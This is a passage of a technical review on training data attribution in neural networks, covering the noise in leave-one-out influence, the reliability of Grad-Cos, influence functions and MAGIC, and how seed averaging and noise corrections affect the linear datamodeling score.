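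This may explain why the MNIST3 result for batches looks much better than Karthikeyan and Søgaard's. Nguyen and colleagues read the mean of 0.025 as evidence that almost every training image consistently influences every test image, whatever the batches. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that new data orders preserved only 17% of the top leave-one-out list on their two-class MNIST data. These findings can both be true if the effects are real on average but small compared with the variation between runs, or if they all differ from zero but are too similar in size to rank stably.

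The p-values are not calibrated either. If no training image had any effect, a correct test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, but the mean on CIFAR-10 is 0.692. This is probably because the networks trained with and without an image had the same starting weights. Some of the noise then cancels in the average $\bar\tau$, but the variance $v$ includes pairings of networks with different starting weights, where it doesn't cancel. This makes the p-values too large.

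Dividing by $T^2$ has the opposite effect because it treats 2,500 pairings as independent observations, although they all come from ten runs with the image and ten without it. The two problems bias the p-values in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so the p-values can't be read as literal probabilities.

### Larger datasets and larger models

Leave-one-out influence did not become consistently harder to detect as the dataset grew, although each example should matter less in a larger dataset. With different starting weights, the mean p-value on MNIST3 rose from 0.058 with 30 training images to 0.714 with 90, then fell to 0.331 with 150. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 0.54 and 0.70 for all sizes from 100 to 600 images, with no clear trend.

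Nguyen and colleagues suggest that enlarging the dataset at first adds noise, because the batches can be composed in more ways, and later reduces the variance of each image's influence, because that influence becomes so small. The second half of this explanation is doubtful because the p-value compares the effect with the noise, so it stays the same if both shrink in proportion. Each dataset size also required a different sample of images, so some of the ups and downs may be due to chance.

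The experiment on the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images used a random sample of 100 training images and ten test images. The mean p-value was 0.761, the highest for any experiment with this network. This fits the simple expectation but doesn't explain the irregular pattern in the small datasets.

The effect of model size is also less clear than the MNIST3 comparison suggests. The mean p-value rises from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 with a third convolutional layer and 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger type of image model. But according to the appendix, the three-layer network had varying starting weights. The two-layer network's mean p-value with varying starting weights was 0.331, so the extra layer made little difference.

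The jump from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.786 for the transformer is real, since batches varied for both. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to model complexity, but pretraining could also explain it. They started from a pretrained transformer and trained only a small adapter, with about as many trainable weights as the three-layer network. On CIFAR-10, this model classified 89% of the test images correctly after training on 500 examples, so most of its ability must have come from pretraining. Removing one of those examples would then change little, and even modest noise could hide the effect.

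### Pairs with little noise

Every experiment with the small convolutional networks included some pairs with low p-values, though the number varied widely. The transformer had almost none. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating estimators only on these low-noise pairs, and using attribution only where such pairs exist. Their results also give reason to be wary of estimators that look much more stable than leave-one-out influence itself, as Grad-Cos did.

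Restricting the evaluation to low-noise pairs avoids penalising an estimator for failing to predict noise. But even a correct test would select 5% of pairs with no effect, or 6,750 of the 135,000 pairs on MNIST3. Someone who picks pairs with low p-values should therefore confirm them with new runs before using them as a ground truth.

Finding the pairs also takes the repeated retraining that estimators are supposed to make unnecessary, so a way to find them with less computation would be very useful. Estimators other than Grad-Cos tended to vary most on the pairs where leave-one-out influence varied most. However, their p-values correlated poorly with those of leave-one-out influence, so users cannot yet use an estimator to identify which pairs to trust.

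### Holding every random choice fixed

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, removes the noise by fixing all the random choices. If $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ in the training loss, with 1 for inclusion and 0 for removal, the output on the query becomes an ordinary function $f(w)$. MAGIC predicts it with a straight-line approximation around the full dataset:

$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\nabla f(\mathbf 1)^\top(w-\mathbf 1)$$

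An algorithm called REPLAY computes the gradient by going backwards through the training run. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the examples' weights would have altered the update, and how that would have affected the final output. It then sums these contributions over all steps. One such gradient covers every training example, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* points out that it therefore predicts the effect of removing any subset.

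To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The Spearman correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. The best existing methods reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Part of this gap arises because the older methods are designed to predict the average over seeds rather than the behaviour of one particular run.

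These results show that fixed-seed influence is at least partly predictable, but they depend on what Ilyas and Engstrom call smooth training, where small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the gradient. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust them. One simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, although the method then ignores the influence of the data in those steps. The predictions also became less accurate when they removed more data, up to 20%, because the linear approximation gets worse further from the full dataset.

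High accuracy for one seed does not mean that the ranking will hold for another, and Ilyas and Engstrom do not report comparing rankings across seeds. They correctly argue that averaging a perfect single-model method over many seeds would give a perfect predictor of expected behaviour. The number of seeds needed depends on how much the gradients vary between runs.

Such an experiment is feasible for a few queries. On CIFAR-10, one query takes about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, which is three to five times as long as training the network. Repeating one query with 100 seeds would take about 25 hours and produce 100 complete rankings of the 50,000 images. By comparison, 100 leave-one-out retrainings for every image would require 5 million runs.

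### The linear datamodeling score

The test that Ilyas and Engstrom used is a version of the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the most common way of checking attribution scores against retraining. The standard version uses new random choices for each retrained model. It has these steps:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, often half the data each.
2. Retrain on each subset $S$, several times with different seeds, and average the outputs on the query to estimate $F_q(S)$.
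3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset to get a prediction $G_q(S)$.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and average outputs across the $M$ subsets, and average it over queries.

The LDS uses every example's score, not only those at the top. If the examples' true effects are additive, the Pearson version equals the correlation between the attribution scores and the true effects. A correlation of 0.96 would still leave about a fifth of the top 10% wrong, by the Gaussian calculation used earlier. Conversely, a single wildly inaccurate score can sharply lower the LDS of an otherwise good list, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes.

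Removing half the data has a much larger effect than removing one example, so the effect is easier to detect. But each retraining still adds noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) works out how this noise affects the score.

### How training noise lowers the measured score

The output of a model retrained on subset $S$ with seed $s$ is the expected output over seeds plus noise, $f_q(S,s)=F_q(S)+\varepsilon$. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of the expected output across subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the noise. Averaging over $R$ seeds leaves the expected output unchanged and divides the noise variance by $R$, so the variance of the averages across subsets is $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$.

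The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs. But a correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and the noise makes one of these larger. If $r$ is the Pearson correlation without noise, the measured correlation is on average

$$r_R=\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the noise-to-signal ratio. Drawing more subsets does not remove this bias, because the noise is present in every one of them.

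To estimate $\lambda$, Vary and colleagues trained ResNet-9 from scratch on 300 subsets of CIFAR-10 with 40 seeds each, for a total of 12,000 networks. They also fine-tuned two language models 8,000 times each, BERT on QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles). The table gives their median $\lambda$ over queries. The other columns are this report's calculations from that median.

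| | $\lambda$ | Measured share of $r$, 1 seed | Measured share of $r$, 5 seeds | Correlation of two ground truths, 1 seed each | Correlation of two ground truths, 5 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

With one seed per subset on CIFAR-10, the factor is $1/\sqrt{1+3.43}=0.48$, so even a perfect attribution method would score only 0.48. With five seeds, a common choice, the factor is $1/\sqrt{1+3.43/5}=0.77$. A method with a true correlation of 0.5 on both CIFAR-10 and QNLI would then score 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on QNLI, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it works better on language.

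The last two columns indicate how reproducible the ground truth is. If two laboratories retrain on the same subsets with different seeds, their results correlate at $1/(1+\lambda/R)$, the square of the factor above. On QNLI and WikiText-2, five seeds per subset are enough for both to get nearly the same ground truth. On CIFAR-10, the correlation would be a moderate 0.59 with five seeds and still only 0.85 with 20.

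The difference may come from pretraining. The language models began each run from the same pretrained weights, whereas every CIFAR-10 network had its own random starting weights. But the tasks, architectures and outputs also differed, so we can't tell from these three cases whether pretraining is the reason.

### Correcting for the noise

Vary and colleagues remove the bias without averaging the noise away. They train at least two models per subset and use the differences between them to estimate how much noise there is. The steps are:

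1. For each subset, compute the variance of the outputs across its $R$ seeds, and average these variances to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
2. Compute the variance of the subset averages, which contains both signal and noise.
3. Subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ to estimate $\sigma_F^2$.
4. Use the corrected variance when calculating the correlation.

Suppose the signal variance on CIFAR-10 is 1 and the noise variance is 3.43. With two seeds per subset, the averages have a variance of $1+3.43/2=2.715$. We can estimate the noise variance from the differences between seeds, then subtract half of it from 2.715 to recover the signal variance of 1. Charles Spearman proposed this kind of correction in 1904 for correlations between imperfect measurements.

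The correction makes better use of a fixed number of retrainings. Without it, a researcher must choose between more seeds per subset, which reduces the bias, and more subsets, which makes the correlation more precise. Vary and colleagues prove that their bound on the error shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$ for $N$ retrainings under the best compromise, and as $N^{-1/2}$ with the correction. Halving the bound therefore takes eight times as many retrainings without the correction and four times as many with it.

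In their experiments, two seeds per subset were enough to reproduce the usual five-seed LDS with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings. To match existing evaluations, they put the five-seed bias back in for this comparison by dividing the corrected correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/5}$. The advantage on CIFAR-10 was greater when they estimated the noise-free score instead, as the correction with two seeds left much less bias than plain averaging over 20 seeds.

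They derived the correction for Pearson correlation and converted the results to Spearman, assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly Gaussian. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds, departures from this assumption changed the score by less than 0.006 on average. They also corrected a bias in Spearman correlation, which comes out slightly too low when there are few subsets. For Gaussian data with a true value of 0.5, ten subsets give 0.46 on average. With this correction, 32 subsets of CIFAR-10 gave as accurate an LDS as 96 without it.

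The correction recovers a correlation averaged over many subsets, so it improves the evaluation of an attribution method. It does not reduce the noise in the retrained outputs, and engineers cannot use it to determine which of two training images matters more.

### From half the data to a single example

These values of $\lambda$ are for removing half the data, and the ratio for removing a single example is far higher. If the effects of individual examples add up, the variance of the expected output across random halves of $n$ examples is about $n/4$ times the variance across single removals, while the noise stays roughly the same. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ would therefore rise from 3.43 to about 43,000.

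With independent seeds, two sets of leave-one-out scores would correlate at 0.5 only after about that many retrainings per image. The same calculation gives about 2,400 retrainings per example for QNLI and 450 for WikiText-2, whose training set has only 4,656 passages. These figures are rough, since effects do not add up exactly and shared seeds could reduce the noise. But they help explain why a ground truth can be fairly reproducible for random halves of a dataset and almost pure noise for single examples.

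MAGIC's test needs a fixed seed. For a random 1% of CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ would be about 87, so even a perfect prediction of the expected output would correlate at only about 0.1 with single retrainings that each used a new seed.

An engineer who wants to check her list by retraining should therefore remove the suspect images together. Suppose each of ten images shifts the average loss on the antelope by 2% of the standard deviation between runs. By the earlier formula, detecting one image's effect takes about 20,000 independent runs on each side of the comparison. If the ten effects add up, detecting their combined effect takes about 200 runs per side. The test can show that the group matters, but not which images are responsible.

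## Why a reproducible ranking can still be wrong

Suppose a language model states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and someone ranks the training documents by how many words they share with that statement. The method uses only the text, so retraining the model cannot change the list, and agreement between runs is perfect. But a page explaining why Sydney is not the capital would rank near the top, even though training on it probably made the error less likely.

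Scoring training examples by how many words they share with a test example is perfectly reliable, because independent repetitions return the same scores. Reliability differs from faithfulness, which is how well the scores predict the effect of changing the training data and retraining the model. Word counts are faithful only to the extent that shared words correlate with influence.

### Rankings that ignore the model

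Similarity does often go with influence. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) tested this on diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise from a random starting image. They generated a set of pictures and ranked the training images for each one. They then removed every training image that ranked in the top 2% for any picture, retrained the model from scratch and generated the pictures again from the same starting noise. The score below is the probability that a picture changes more after this removal than after removing the same number of random images, so 0.5 means no better than random.

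| Ranking method | Uses the trained model | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | no | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | no | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | yes | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | yes | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| TID | yes | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |

Rankings based on CLIP and DINO, two separate image-recognition models, depend only on how similar two images are, so for a given picture they would be the same for any retrained model. They still beat random removal on all three datasets. On the captioned photographs of MS-COCO, they did about as well as D-TRAK and DAS, which use gradients, but on the paintings of ArtBench-10 they did far worse. Although these rankings were perfectly reproducible, their faithfulness ranged from competitive to poor depending on the data.

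*DATE-LM* (2025) includes a similar test for language models, using training data that contained false facts, such as "Italy" changed to "Canada". Retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity reduced false answers more when attribution methods ranked the examples than when baseline methods did. The results average five rounds of answers after retraining, which reduces the effect of randomness in the answers but not in the training.

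Some common checks on attribution methods would not expose a ranking based on similarity. One check uses a copy of a training example as the query and requires that example to rank first. A method that counts shared words passes every time. Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that this check is misleading. They draw two classes of points where removing the point that matches the query hardly moves the boundary between the classes, while removing a different point near the boundary moves it a lot. In that case, a method that always ranks the matching point first is consistently wrong.

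Grad-Cos measures influence by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, and *dattri* points out that the angle between a gradient and itself is always zero. Every training example therefore has a self-influence of exactly 1 in every run, so these scores can't be used to find mislabelled data.

### The square-root bound

Low reliability does limit faithfulness. Let $s_i$ be the score of example $i$ in one run, $m_i$ its average score over all possible runs, and $e_i=s_i-m_i$ the noise in that run. Let $y_i$ be the example's expected influence, the target. The reliability $r$ is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from the averages:

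$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{\operatorname{Var}(m)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

Noise that is unrelated to expected influence lowers the correlation with it in the same way that training noise lowers the measured LDS. For a single run's scores, the correlation with the target is

$$\operatorname{corr}(s,y)=\sqrt{r}\;\operatorname{corr}(m,y)\le\sqrt{r}$$

Vary and colleagues use the same relation for predictions about random subsets of the data. They write $c$ for the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in the predictions, so the reliability is $1/(1+c)$ and the factor is $1/\sqrt{1+c}$.

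Karthikeyan and Søgaard found a Pearson correlation of 0.008 between influence-function scores on MNIST from networks with different starting weights and data orders. The square root, 0.09, is the ceiling, so a single network's scores could hardly have shown which images matter on average. For representer points, the correlation was 0.896, which gives a ceiling of 0.95. A ceiling that high allows for accurate scores but doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because $\operatorname{corr}(m,y)$ could still be zero or negative.

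The ceiling is higher than the reliability unless both are 0 or 1. With a reliability of 0.8, a run's scores can correlate with the target at up to 0.89. By the Gaussian calculation used earlier, two runs would then share 56% of their top tenth, but each could share up to 68% with the correct list. A run's list can be closer to the correct list than to another run's list because both runs contain noise and the target does not.

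One assumption behind the bound is that the noise is unrelated to the target. This is reasonable when the target is expected influence, but not when it is an example's influence in one particular run. For example, MAGIC's fixed-seed scores share the same random choices as their target, so the scores can match the target closely even if another seed gives a different ranking.

The repetitions must also be independent. Checkpoints from the same run share much of their noise, so their agreement overstates the reliability and makes the ceiling too high. The formula is exact for Pearson correlation but only approximate for Spearman correlation, and it describes the whole pool rather than the top of the list. In the two-class networks, much of the correlation between runs came from separating the classes, so we can infer little about the order within a class from a ceiling near 1.

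### Grad-Cos and overconfidence

Nguyen and colleagues found an estimator that was far more stable than the retraining results it is supposed to approximate. These are the mean p-values for the two-layer network with different starting weights, where a lower value means less noise relative to the average influence:

| | MNIST3 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out influence | 0.331 | 0.692 |
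| Influence functions | 0.352 | 0.575 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.363 | 0.587 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.003 | 0.356 |

Influence functions and Grad-Dot were about as noisy as leave-one-out influence, but Grad-Cos was much less noisy. Nguyen and colleagues interpret Grad-Cos's stability as overconfidence and advise practitioners to be wary of methods that are "unreasonably stable" when the ground truth is not. The pattern persisted in larger models. For a vision transformer trained on MNIST3, when only the batches varied, the mean p-value was 0.093 for Grad-Cos and 0.786 for leave-one-out influence.

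The warning is sensible, but the p-values alone do not establish overconfidence. They test whether an average differs from zero, and a cosine that is always between 0.90 and 0.95 passes that test easily, whatever the example's real influence. A leave-one-out score is also the difference between the losses of two trained networks, each with its own noise, while a Grad-Cos score comes from a single network, so one would expect leave-one-out scores to be noisier even if Grad-Cos were an excellent estimator.

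Grad-Cos differs from Grad-Dot only in dividing by the lengths of the gradients, so this step must account for the drop from 0.363 to 0.003. The length of an example's gradient depends on how well a particular network has fitted it, which can vary a lot between runs. It is unclear whether removing the length also removes useful information. Liu and colleagues found that putting the gradient lengths back into TID lowered its score on CIFAR-10 from 0.835 to 0.783 in diffusion models. They regard the lengths as a nuisance that reflects how difficult an image is and how much noise it contains. But noise levels are specific to diffusion models, so the result may not carry over to classifiers. *dattri* tested classifiers and generative models, and gave Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos the same overall rating, "better than random", for predicting the outputs of retrained neural networks. Dividing by length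 made Grad-Cos far more stable on MNIST3, but brought no clear gain in faithfulness in these tests.

### Whether stable scores track expected influence

A defender of Grad-Cos could reply that it estimates expected influence, which is the average over all runs, rather than influence in a single run. A good estimate of that average should be stable even where individual leave-one-out results are mostly noise.

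This reply has some theoretical support, though not for Grad-Cos. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that, in their distributional framework, influence functions are a limit of unrolled differentiation. Unrolled differentiation traces the effect of a small change in the data through the steps of training. Their derivation does not need a convex loss. But influence functions were among the least stable estimators in the small image classifiers, where their single-run scores were too noisy to use.

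Researchers can also test the reply. If an estimator tracks expected influence, its correlation with leave-one-out scores should rise as those scores are averaged over more seeds. Suppose the estimator's true correlation with expected influence is 0.6 and leave-one-out scores from one seed have a reliability of 0.04. The measured correlation would be 0.12 with one seed and about 0.54 with 100. If the estimator were stable but unrelated to influence, the correlation would stay near zero with any number of seeds.

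The closest existing test is evidence against the reply. Nguyen and colleagues compared average scores over ten runs on MNIST3 and found that none of the estimators' averages correlated with the leave-one-out averages. Noise in the leave-one-out averages would have weakened any correlation, so this result does not rule out a modest relation. Splitting the leave-one-out runs into two halves and checking how well their averages agree would show how much the noise weakened it.

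The estimators did correlate with the change in loss after one additional training step on the example. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the estimators capture a small, local change to a finished model, while leave-one-out retraining can change the whole course of training. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* similarly concludes from earlier work that influence functions can be a good approximation of something other than leave-one-out retraining. An estimator may therefore be stable and accurate but measure a different quantity from the one the user wants.

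Evidence from larger changes to the data is more favourable, at least for influence functions. The LDS tests expected effects directly, because it averages the retrained outputs over seeds. Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC, a version of influence functions with an approximate Hessian, on a fine-tuned GPT-2. They averaged the scores over ten models, so the result does not show how faithful a single run's list would be.

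### Finding planted examples

Karthikeyan and Søgaard had rejected leave-one-out influence as a gold standard, so they tested the estimators on examples whose effect they had planted. They added a small visual trigger to 100 zeros among the 1,000 MNIST training images and relabelled them as ones. A network trained on these data learns to classify any zero with the trigger as a one. For the queries, they used 100 test zeros with the same trigger. They did the same on CoMNIST with the letters A and B.

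For each query, they averaged the scores of the planted images and of the clean images in each class. An estimator passed if the planted images scored clearly higher. The main result averaged scores over 20 networks, with error bars showing the highest and lowest results from individual networks.

According to the caption of their stability table, the least sensitive methods, representer points, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos, were also the worst at this task. Their figure only partly supports this. Every estimator passed on MNIST, and Grad-Cos also passed on CoMNIST, as did both versions of TracIn. The introduction lists Grad-Cos among the methods that failed on one dataset, which contradicts both the figure's caption and the discussion of the results. The table below shows the CoMNIST results alongside the agreement between pairs of networks trained on the clean data with different starting weights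 and data orders.

| Estimator | Pearson correlation between runs | Top-10% overlap | Found the planted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.00 | 25% | no |
| TracIn, idealised | 0.24 | 23% | yes |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.71 | 61% | yes |
| Representer points | 0.50 | 62% | no |
| Grad-Dot | 0.53 | 65% | no |
| Grad-Cos | 0.99 | 35% | yes |

Neither measure of stability separates the estimators that passed from those that failed. The two estimators with the highest overlaps failed, while idealised TracIn, which had the lowest, passed. Grad-Cos has the highest correlation but only a moderate overlap, so whether it counts as one of the most stable methods depends on the measure. Stability was a poor guide to which methods would work in these results, but they don't show that stable methods are worse.

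The test is also fairly easy to pass. Influence functions passed it on MNIST even though their scores from different networks had almost no correlation. Averaging over 100 planted images, 100 queries and 20 networks can reveal a small difference between groups even if the individual scores are nearly all noise. An engineer looking for planted images would need reliable individual scores, because she would not know in advance which images were planted.

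### Stability and removal in a tabular model

*From Behavior to Provenance*, from October 2026, measured both the stability and the faithfulness of the same estimators. It used a small model that makes predictions from tables of data and was pretrained on 5,000 synthetic tasks. The researchers removed the top-ranked 5% of tasks, retrained the model and measured its performance on real tasks. The removal gap is how much worse this model performed than one retrained after removing the same number of random tasks, measured in ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers repeated the test within the tasks that contained a shortcut, a misleading clue to the answer.

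| Estimator | Stability | Square root of stability | Removal gap, all tasks | Removal gap, shortcut tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.92 | +0.008 | +0.030 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.89 | +0.002 | +0.023 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.88 | +0.001 | +0.008 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.84 | −0.005 | −0.002 |

Here the more stable estimators were also the more faithful, in the same order on both removal tests. But with only four estimators, two unrelated orderings would match one time in 24, and the two tests are not independent. The gaps across all tasks are also small. The effect of random removal had an uncertainty of 0.004, and only the gap for influence functions is clearly larger than that.

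Noise in the rankings can't explain the differences in faithfulness. The square-root bound gives ceilings from 0.84 to 0.92, though these may all be somewhat too high because the stability figures combine different seeds with different checkpoints. Representation similarity, which ranks tasks by how similarly the model represents them, was fairly reproducible, with a ceiling only slightly below that of influence functions. Yet removing its top tasks did less damage than removing random ones.

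The study also shows that a method can be better at finding examples of the right kind but worse at picking out the ones that matter. Shortcut tasks were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole pool, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. But among the shortcut tasks, influence functions were better at picking those whose removal changed the model. A test with planted examples, like the one on MNIST, measures only how well a method finds examples of the right kind.

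Grouping the tasks by generating mechanism raised the stability of representation similarity from 0.70 to 0.72, a smaller gain than the slight ones for the other three estimators. The introduction gives the overall improvement as 0.82 to 0.86 without naming the estimators. The figures average 0.78 and 0.83 across all four estimators, but 0.81 and 0.86 without representation similarity, so the introduction probably describes the other three, with a small difference from rounding. A more stable summary by mechanism may help decide what kind of data to generate, but it does not identify which individual tasks to remove.

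### A steady average over changing lists

A faithfulness score can be reproducible even when the lists behind it are not. In *dattri*, the LDS was steady across five training seeds for a small MNIST digit network and a ResNet-9 that classifies cats and dogs. The researchers tested the scores from all five models on the same random subsets of the data. They also kept the model fixed and used five different sets of subsets, and the error bars were again mostly small.

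This shows that a comparison between methods does not depend much on which model is used. It is weaker evidence about the lists of influential examples, because the reported LDS is an average over 500 test images. A method could predict well for one image with the first seed and for a different image with the second, and the average would hardly change. The error bars also show the standard error of the mean. If that error is calculated over five seeds, the standard deviation of single runs is about 2.2 times as large.

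The lists can change between runs even if the LDS stays the same for every query. Suppose each run's scores correlate with the examples' true effects at exactly 0.3. The square-root bound then allows a reliability as low as $0.3^2=0.09$. At that minimum, the Gaussian calculation gives an overlap of about 13% between two runs' top tenths, barely more than the 10% expected by chance. With a reliability of 1, the two lists would be identical and the LDS would still be 0.3.

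## Averaging scores over independently trained models

The engineer could train ten networks, score the training images with each one and rank the images by average score, instead of comparing two lists. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend this for every estimator, so that the scores cover the model states that training is likely to reach.

Let $s_i^{(1)},\dots,s_i^{(m)}$ be the scores of example $i$ in $m$ independent runs. Their mean is

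$$\bar s_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}s_i^{(t)}$$

As $m$ grows, $\bar s_i$ approaches the expected score $\mu_i=\mathbb{E}[s_i]$. If the scores are leave-one-out influences, $\mu_i$ is the example's expected influence. If they come from an estimator, $\mu_i$ is the estimator's expected output, which can be far from the expected influence. Averaging reduces noise but does not correct bias, so if an estimator systematically scores the wrong images too high, their average scores will also be too high, however many models are used.

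### How fast the noise falls

Each score is the expected score plus noise, $s_i^{(t)}=\mu_i+e_i^{(t)}$. Let $\sigma_e^2$ be the variance of the noise and $\sigma_\mu^2$ the variance of the expected scores across examples. For independent runs, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, so the noise in the sum of $m$ scores has variance $m\sigma_e^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$:

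$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s_i-\mu_i)=\frac{m\sigma_e^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}$$

The differences between the expected scores stay the same. The reliability of a single run is $r=\sigma_\mu^2/(\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_e^2)$, so $\sigma_e^2/\sigma_\mu^2=(1-r)/r$. The reliability of the mean is therefore

$$r_m=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_e^2/m}=\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a psychological test becomes when one makes it longer. Solving it for $m$ with a target of 0.9 gives $m=9(1-r)/r$, and a target of 0.99 gives $m=99(1-r)/r$:

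| Reliability of one run | Runs for 0.9 | Runs for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 891 |
| 0.01 | 891 | 9,801 |

By the Gaussian calculation used earlier, even with a reliability of 0.9, two averaged rankings share only about 69% of their top tenth, and reaching 90% takes a reliability of 0.99. Once $m$ is large, the share of the top list that changes falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

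### Two sets of 20 networks

Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested averaging on their two-class problems by training two separate sets of 20 networks, each network with its own starting weights and data order. They averaged the scores within each set, then compared the two averages for each of the 200 test images. The baseline is the agreement between single networks, averaged over 50 pairs. The predicted values in the MNIST table come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the baseline correlations, which Karthikeyan and Søgaard did not do.

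| MNIST | Top-10% overlap, single networks | Top-10% overlap, 20-network means | Pearson, single networks | Pearson predicted for 20 | Pearson observed for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | 68% | 93% | 0.896 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Grad-Cos | 62% | 89% | 0.929 | 1.00 | 0.996 |
| Grad-Dot | 58% | 87% | 0.759 | 0.98 | 0.960 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 62% | 82% | 0.811 | 0.99 | 0.939 |
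| TracIn, idealised | 22% | 19% | 0.411 | 0.93 | 0.667 |
| Influence functions | 29% | 29% | 0.008 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 26% | 0.238 | 0.86 | 0.595 |

Averaging worked well for the four estimators that were already fairly stable. With representer points, only seven of the top 100 images changed between the two sets, as the Gaussian calculation predicts for a correlation of 0.995. On CoMNIST, the overlap rose from 61% to 83% for the checkpoint version of TracIn and from 35% to 62% for Grad-Cos.

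Averaging made the scores from the idealised version of TracIn more correlated but no more useful. On MNIST, the averaged scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.71 and an overlap of 19%, about what a method would achieve by recognising the digit alone. Averaging seems to have done little more than sharpen the distinction between the digits. A likely reason is that this version gives extra credit to images seen early, so the top of a 20-run average would fill with images that happened to come first in one of those runs.

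For influence functions, the formula gives about 1,100 runs for a reliability of 0.9, which is probably too low because the observed correlation was below the prediction. Averaging might never work for this version of the method. When negative curvature nearly cancels the damping term, the scores are divided by a number close to zero and become very large. Their distribution has such heavy tails that it has no finite mean, and the average of 20 scores varies as much as a single score. The overlap stays above chance because images with large gradients still get the most extreme scores, whether positive or negative. This explanation is an inference from the influence-function formula, but it fits both the zero correlation and the unchanged overlap. Versions with only positive divisors, such as EK-FAC, avoid the problem.

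### Why leave-one-out influence gained less than predicted

Leave-one-out influence scores from single runs had a correlation of 0.238. From this, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.86 between averages over 20 runs, but the measured value was only 0.595. Karthikeyan and Søgaard had expected the leave-one-out average to be noisy in a small sample, but the formula already allows for ordinary noise, so something else must account for the gap. They did not investigate it, but there are two plausible reasons.

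One possible explanation is that the correlations are averages over queries. The formula rises steeply at low reliabilities and then flattens, so applying it to an average overstates the result when queries differ in reliability. Suppose that 64% of the test images have a reliability of 0.37 and the rest have a reliability of zero, for an average of 0.24. Averaging scores over 20 runs raises the first group to 0.92 and leaves the rest at zero. The new average is 0.59, almost exactly what Karthikeyan and Søgaard observed. In that case, averaging would have worked well for most queries but not helped the rest at all.

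The other possible reason is heavy tails. Suppose that, for a given query, one run in 20 is so erratic that its noise dominates any average that includes it. Only about 10% of pairs of single runs include such a run, so the baseline is little affected, but 64% of sets of 20 include at least one. Replacing the mean with a median would show whether this is the cause, because a median ignores a few extreme values. With only one pair of 20-network sets, some of the gap could also be due to chance.

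### Methods that average by design

Some attribution methods retrain so often that averaging is part of their definition. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure influence as the change in the probability that a network classifies a test image correctly. They train $t$ networks, each with new random choices on a random 70% of the data. For each training image, they subtract the accuracy of the networks that did not see it from the accuracy of those that did. Every network therefore contributes to the estimate for every training image, whereas ordinary leave-one-out needs separate retrainings for each. They prove that the expected squared error is at most

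$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}+\frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

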